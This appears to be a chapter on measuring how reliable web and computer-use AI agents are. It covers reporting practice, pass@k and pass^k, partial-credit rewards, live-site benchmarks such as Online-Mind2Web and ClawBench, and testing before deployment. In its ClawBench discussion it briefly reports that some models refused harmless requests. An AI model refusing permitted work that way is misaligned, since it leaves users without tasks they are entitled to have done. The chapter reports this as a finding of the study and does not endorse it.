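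### A reporting list

The items below follow the order in which a team would normally produce them.

1. Task identifiers and the selection rule: a task number may not be enough. WebShop shuffles its tasks every time it starts, so Potamitis and colleagues fixed the random seed before taking tasks 5 to 54. Without that seed, the same numbers refer to different instructions. Publishing the instructions themselves avoids the problem. The paper should also list the tasks used for tuning, which in their case were numbers 55 to 69.

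2. Runs: the paper should give the number of complete runs of each configuration, their dates, the exact model version and the temperature. It should also say whether a score is the average, the best or the only one. The date matters because the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found that some providers replace a model without changing its name.

3. The paired difference and its interval: the main result is the lead of one architecture over the other, with a 95% interval. The paper should say whether the interval applies only to the tasks tested or to similar tasks as well. Small counts of successes need one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

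4. Success rate beside average reward: the two can move in opposite directions, as in the results from Lee and colleagues. Reporting both also makes it easier to compare papers. Fleet of Agents has only an average reward for WebShop and Ali and Tseng have only a success rate, so a reader can't put their results on the same scale.

5. Cost: dollars are useful to buyers, but prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Token counts and the date of the prices let readers update the figure. Preparation belongs in the total too. For example, *WebNavigator* reports that mapping WebArena's code-hosting site took 317 minutes and would cost about $0.90 on a rented computer.

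6. Failures and exclusions: readers need to know how many attempts crashed or timed out, and whether these counted as zeros. On three benchmarks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* study, agents ran into a barrier such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. The team also explains why it dropped a whole scaffold from a customer-service benchmark. Its prompt contained actual examples from the test, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs.

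7. A file of per-task results: Ndzomga recommends a single plain table with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, scaffold, model and submission date. For comparisons like those on WebShop, it should also include the run number, reward, cost and any error, and WebArena results need the task's template. One run of all 42 configurations in the AgentOhana table would fill only 8,400 rows. With that file, anyone could make the paired comparisons that the published averages don't allow.

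### One sentence at three strengths

Suppose a paper says, "Our planning agent outperforms ReAct at web navigation." The evidence is that its agent's average reward on WebShop was 0.03 higher than ReAct's, with the same language model in both agents. The experiment determines how much of that sentence is justified.

The table compares three experiments with the same lead of 0.03. It uses the variances from the earlier paired example, where the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.40 and luck accounts for three quarters of their variance.

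| Experiment | 95% interval for the lead | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random tasks, one run | −0.025 to 0.085 on similar tasks | "We found no detectable difference in average reward between the planning agent and ReAct on 200 WebShop tasks." |
| The same 200 tasks, five runs | 0.009 to 0.051 on these tasks; −0.005 to 0.065 on similar tasks | "The planning agent earned a higher average reward than ReAct on these 200 WebShop tasks. We can't say whether it would on others." |
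| 1,000 random tasks, one run | 0.005 to 0.055 on similar tasks | "The planning agent earns a higher average reward than ReAct on WebShop tasks of this kind." |

The lead and its interval should appear next to whichever sentence the paper uses, since a reader may care whether the lead is closer to 0.005 or 0.055.

To claim that two agents perform about the same, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the agents are equally good.

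The term "web navigation" appears in none of the three versions, because all the tasks come from one simulated shop. A claim about web navigation in general needs tests on many sites.

The headline about multi-site tasks could be rewritten in the same way: "With Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebNavigator completed 63.3% of WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with a published 61.7% for CUGA, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the 48 multi-site tasks, WebNavigator completed 72.9% and CUGA 35.4%, but the two agents may have used different models." This is less exciting than "more than doubling", but it shows where WebNavigator seems to improve on CUGA.

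## What a benchmark gain says about reliability in use

Suppose a new shopping agent completes 66% of a benchmark's tasks and the old one completes 60%. A company deciding whether to switch needs to know whether the gain is real, whether it would hold on other websites, and whether a customer can depend on the agent to get an order right. Error bars and paired tests address only the first question. The second requires results from many sites, and the third requires repeated attempts at each task and a look at what happens when the agent fails.

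### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate describes a single attempt at each task, while pass@k and pass^k describe *k* independent attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed, both averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, that task contributes 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> to pass@k and *p*<sup>k</sup> to pass^k. When *k* is 1, both equal the average success rate.

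Since nobody knows *p*, researchers estimate both measures from repeated runs. With *T* attempts at each of *n* tasks and *c<sub>i</sub>* successes on task *i*, Bjarnason and colleagues use

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{T-c_i}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

Each bracketed pair counts the ways to choose *k* attempts. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Three pairs contain two successes, so the task's pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains two failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which is too high on average because it allows a successful attempt to be paired with itself. *T* must be at least *k*, so a paper with one run per task can't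 report either measure for any *k* above 1.

Two agents with the same average can behave very differently. Both of these agents average 60%:

| | Always solves the same 60% of tasks | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

The 8% is 0.6 to the fifth power. If a user asks for the same report every Monday, the first agent would either succeed every week or fail every week, depending on the report. The second agent would have a 92% chance of failing at least once in five weeks.

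This difference appears only when the agents repeat the same task. If a user gives each agent five different tasks drawn at random, each has an 8% chance of completing all five.

Real agents fall between these extremes. These are results for two of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times:

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
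| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Dividing an agent's pass^5 by its average success rate gives the chance that, after succeeding once at a random task, it would succeed four more times. This chance is only 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2. A single success is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a task dependably. The WebArena agent that Ye and colleagues ran three times also had a pass@3 well above its pass^3.

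A gain in the average success rate can leave pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, almost unchanged. Suppose a new architecture raises the chance of success from 0% to 50% on a fifth of the tasks. The average rises by 10 points, but pass^5 rises by only 0.6 points. If it instead raises the chance from 50% to 100% on a fifth of the tasks, the average again rises by 10 points, but pass^5 rises by 19 points.

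### Higher average reward, fewer correct purchases

On WebShop, partial credit can also make an agent look more useful than it is. Here are invented results for two architectures on 200 tasks:

| Reward | Old architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 tasks | 60 tasks |
| 0.75 | 20 tasks | 80 tasks |
| 0.5 | 40 tasks | 40 tasks |
| 0 | 60 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Average reward | 0.575 | 0.700 |
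| Success rate | 40% | 30% |

The new architecture's average reward is 0.125 higher, but it makes 20 fewer correct purchases. If the attempts with a reward of 0 ended without a purchase, it also buys the wrong item 120 times instead of 60. The reward formula scores a nearly correct purchase higher than no purchase, but a customer who has to return the item may prefer no purchase.

Benchmarks with longer tasks have the same problem. On the business software tasks that Shi and colleagues designed, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available points but fully completed only 4 of 106 tasks. GPT-5.5 earned more points than GPT-5.4 (43.8% against 37.0%) but fully completed only 2 tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 4.

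*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In the CUAWright architecture, the model acts only by writing terminal commands. A version with separate planning and checking agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score from the published 62.7% to 67.3%, while full completions fell from 27.3% to 24.7%. Completions fell by only two or three tasks in each case, which could be due to chance. Still, the gains in partial credit are no evidence that either agent finishes more tasks.

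### Live websites in 2025

In 2025, several companies and research groups were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, which covers only 15 websites, for agents including Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator. Xue and colleagues tested six agents, including these two, on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 websites. Browser Use completed 30.0% of the tasks and Operator 61.3%, a gap of 31 points between agents whose reported WebVoyager scores were about equal.

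Flaws in the older benchmark, WebVoyager, were part of the reason. Xue and colleagues built a very simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results, but didn't use the website any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also marked many failed attempts as successful because it accepted the agents' final answers as true.

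The agents succeeded much less often on longer tasks. The benchmark classes a task as easy if a person needed at most 5 steps, medium for 6 to 10 and hard for 11 or more. The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, so someone who used it only for short tasks would have found it more reliable than they would expect from its overall score.

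Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would complete 77% of 5-step tasks but only 46% of 15-step ones. Real agents can often go back and correct their mistakes. Operator did this more than the others, but it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person and up to 44 minutes on a difficult task.

### Online-Mind2Web in 2026

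Scores on the same benchmark have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a 92.8% success rate for that model using only screenshots. The table shows the results Lu and colleagues published for CUAWright in October 2026, including a screenshot-based baseline from another paper.

| Configuration | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with screenshots | 89.9% | 81.0% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
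| GPT-5.4 with CUAWright | 90.3% | 86.5% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with CUAWright | 92.9% | 87.0% | 90.5% | 89.4% |

The steep drop from easy to hard tasks has almost disappeared with CUAWright, but small open models are still far behind. In *BrowserForge* (2026), extra training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 29.3% to 38.0%.

The exact ranking at the top is unclear. GPT-5.4 has two published scores for screenshot-based use, 92.8% and 83.4%, a wider gap than the one between most of its rivals. *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard run by the browser company Steel, lists Browser Use at 97.0% but notes that this score and OpenAI's came from different judges. The benchmark's own page, OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, keeps human and automatic grading separate. OSU NLP also asks teams to use a particular judge and to start each task on the specified site, because an agent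 that starts from Google may end up doing an easier task elsewhere. The recommended judge agrees with people on about 86% of attempts, so it can't show which of two agents is better when both score around 90% and differ by only a few points.

When scores are this high, Online-Mind2Web also has little room to separate architectures. CUAWright leads the screenshot-based version of GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points, which is less than two standard errors if the runs are independent. On Odysseys, a set of 200 much longer web tasks, CUAWright scores 77.5% and the screenshot-based version scores 33.5%. The baselines came from other papers, so some test conditions may have differed, but a 44-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. A team that tested only on Online-Mind2Web could have missed most of the benefit.

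### Other sites and other kinds of task

An agent's overall score can hide large differences between sites. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lists success rates on ten sites in areas such as email, shopping and housing. OpenAI's computer-use agent ranged from 66.7% on the housing site to 91.1% on the jobs site, and the open model Qwen3.5-122B ranged from 25.6% to 73.9%.

Researchers should treat each site as a single observation when judging whether one agent would beat another on new sites. Anthropic's agent beats OpenAI's on seven of the ten sites, and its average lead over all ten is 2.7 points. The lead has a standard deviation of 5.2 points across sites, so the standard error of the average is 5.2/√10, or 1.6. With only ten sites, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from −1.0 to 6.4 points.

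*WebRetriever* covers far more sites. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, collected 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, drawing on the busiest sites in eight sectors and adding specialist ones. Industry experts, analysts and students wrote tasks for sites they knew. The benchmark tests agents in three ways:

- Navigation: the agent must reach the right page with the right search terms and filters (1,000 tasks).
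- Navigation with instructions: the agent also gets a short manual for the site (1,000 tasks, of which 550 are the same as in the first test).
- Complete tasks: the agent must reach the page and extract the correct answer from its text, documents or charts (100 tasks).

Human graders gave the agents average scores of 21.1% on navigation and 29.2% with instructions. The best agent scored 45.2% with instructions. These scores are much lower than the best ones on Online-Mind2Web, but different agents took the two tests, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder the new sites are. It's also unclear how much of the 8-point gain came from the instructions, because almost half the tasks changed too. Comparing results on the 550 shared tasks would isolate the effect of the instructions.

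The contrast is stronger for tasks that change something on a site. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 purchases, bookings, applications and similar tasks on 144 live sites. A browser extension blocked the final request, so no agent placed an order. All eight models used the same architecture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

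GPT-5.4 therefore has a published score of 92.8% on one set of live sites and 6.5% on another. The two tests also used different architectures, and many failures had little to do with finding the right button. Sites blocked agents that typed or moved the mouse unnaturally, some models refused harmless requests, and others stopped just before the last step. Newer models may have fixed some of these problems since the spring of 2026. Still, a failed booking is just as much a problem for the customer whether the agent or the site's bot detection caused it.

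### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to split reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in total.

| Part | What it covers | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, steps and cost | Five runs of each task |
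| Robustness | How much accuracy survives a change in conditions | Reworded instructions, renamed fields, tool faults |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows | A language model reviews each attempt |

A predictable agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. The overall reliability score excludes safety because averaging could hide disastrous behavior that occurs only 1% of the time.

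One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency hardly improved. Most models handled tool faults well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions.

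The finding has some weaknesses. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models, so the overall score had less room to rise than accuracy did. The measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task, estimated from five runs. An agent with a 60% chance on every task should score 0.04, but its expected score from five runs is 0.23, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored at least as high on consistency as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest the reason is that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

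The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so it can't show which architectures are more reliable. Some newer results look better. GPT-6 Astra's results in *cua-speedrun*, described earlier, give a pass^5 of 84%, close to its average of about 87%.

At the same accuracy, an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is much easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably. One objection is that reliability will improve without separate work as models get better, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

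### When average success is enough

For many uses, the average success rate is still the most important number. Milletarì and Kundu treat success on a single attempt as central because users want a task done without asking again. If every failure is equally bad, the expected value of using an agent once per task depends only on its average success rate.

The table gives the expected value per request for the two agents that average 60%, assuming a completed task is worth $5 and ignoring the cost of running the agent. In the middle column, the company has learned which tasks the consistent agent can't do and no longer gives it those. In the last column, the inconsistent agent gets a second try at a task if it fails the first.

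| Cost of each failure | Either agent, one attempt at every task | Consistent agent, known failures left out | Inconsistent agent, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.60 | $3.00 | $3.64 |
| $20 | −$5.00 | $3.00 | −$7.00 |

The inconsistent agent is the better choice when failures do little harm, because a second attempt often works. If a failure could do serious harm, each retry is another chance for damage. Retrying also requires a person or program to notice the failure, which is easy when an agent searches for a product and finds nothing, but harder when it orders the wrong size.

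Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants and autonomous agents. A tool that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reviews each suggestion, but the same success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds with nobody checking.

Retries also cost money and take time. In the *ClawBench* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per attempt, or about $23 for each task it completed. Qwen 3.5 completed fewer tasks but cost about $4 for each one it completed. For work that someone can easily check and repeat, the cheaper model might be the better first choice.

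### Tests before deployment

A published benchmark can help a company choose two or three agents to try, but the company needs to run its own tests before relying on one.

The company should run each important task at least five times, on different days, and report pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, along with the average success rate. The right *k* depends on the use. For a report that the agent files every working day, pass^5 is the chance of a week without a failure.

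Testers can reword the request, rename buttons, reorder menus, add a pop-up or make a page load slowly, then compare the agent's success rate with its rate on the original version. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail in their fault tests. The company should also repeat a fixed set of tasks every few weeks, because websites and models change.

A single failure rate doesn't show how serious the errors are, so the company should separately count attempts that did nothing, attempts that made a mistake someone could undo, and attempts that spent money or exposed private data. Rare errors take many attempts to rule out. If an agent makes no serious error in 60 independent attempts, the true rate could still be almost 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a serious error.

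A company's best test set is a random sample of its customers' real requests, including the awkward ones. A customer quoted by OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association portals and reported success on 95% at the first attempt and 100% within three. The second figure is a pass@3, so the customer can expect it in use only if its software recognises a failed session and tries again. If every attempt had the same 95% chance of success, about 86% of portals would work three times in a row.

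The company can first test the agent on live sites while blocking the final request, as in the ClawBench experiments, so that mistakes don't reach anyone. After that, the agent can work on real tasks with a person approving each purchase or submission. The company should decide in advance what success rate and how few serious errors it requires before removing the approval step, and it should restore that step whenever it changes the model or the prompt.
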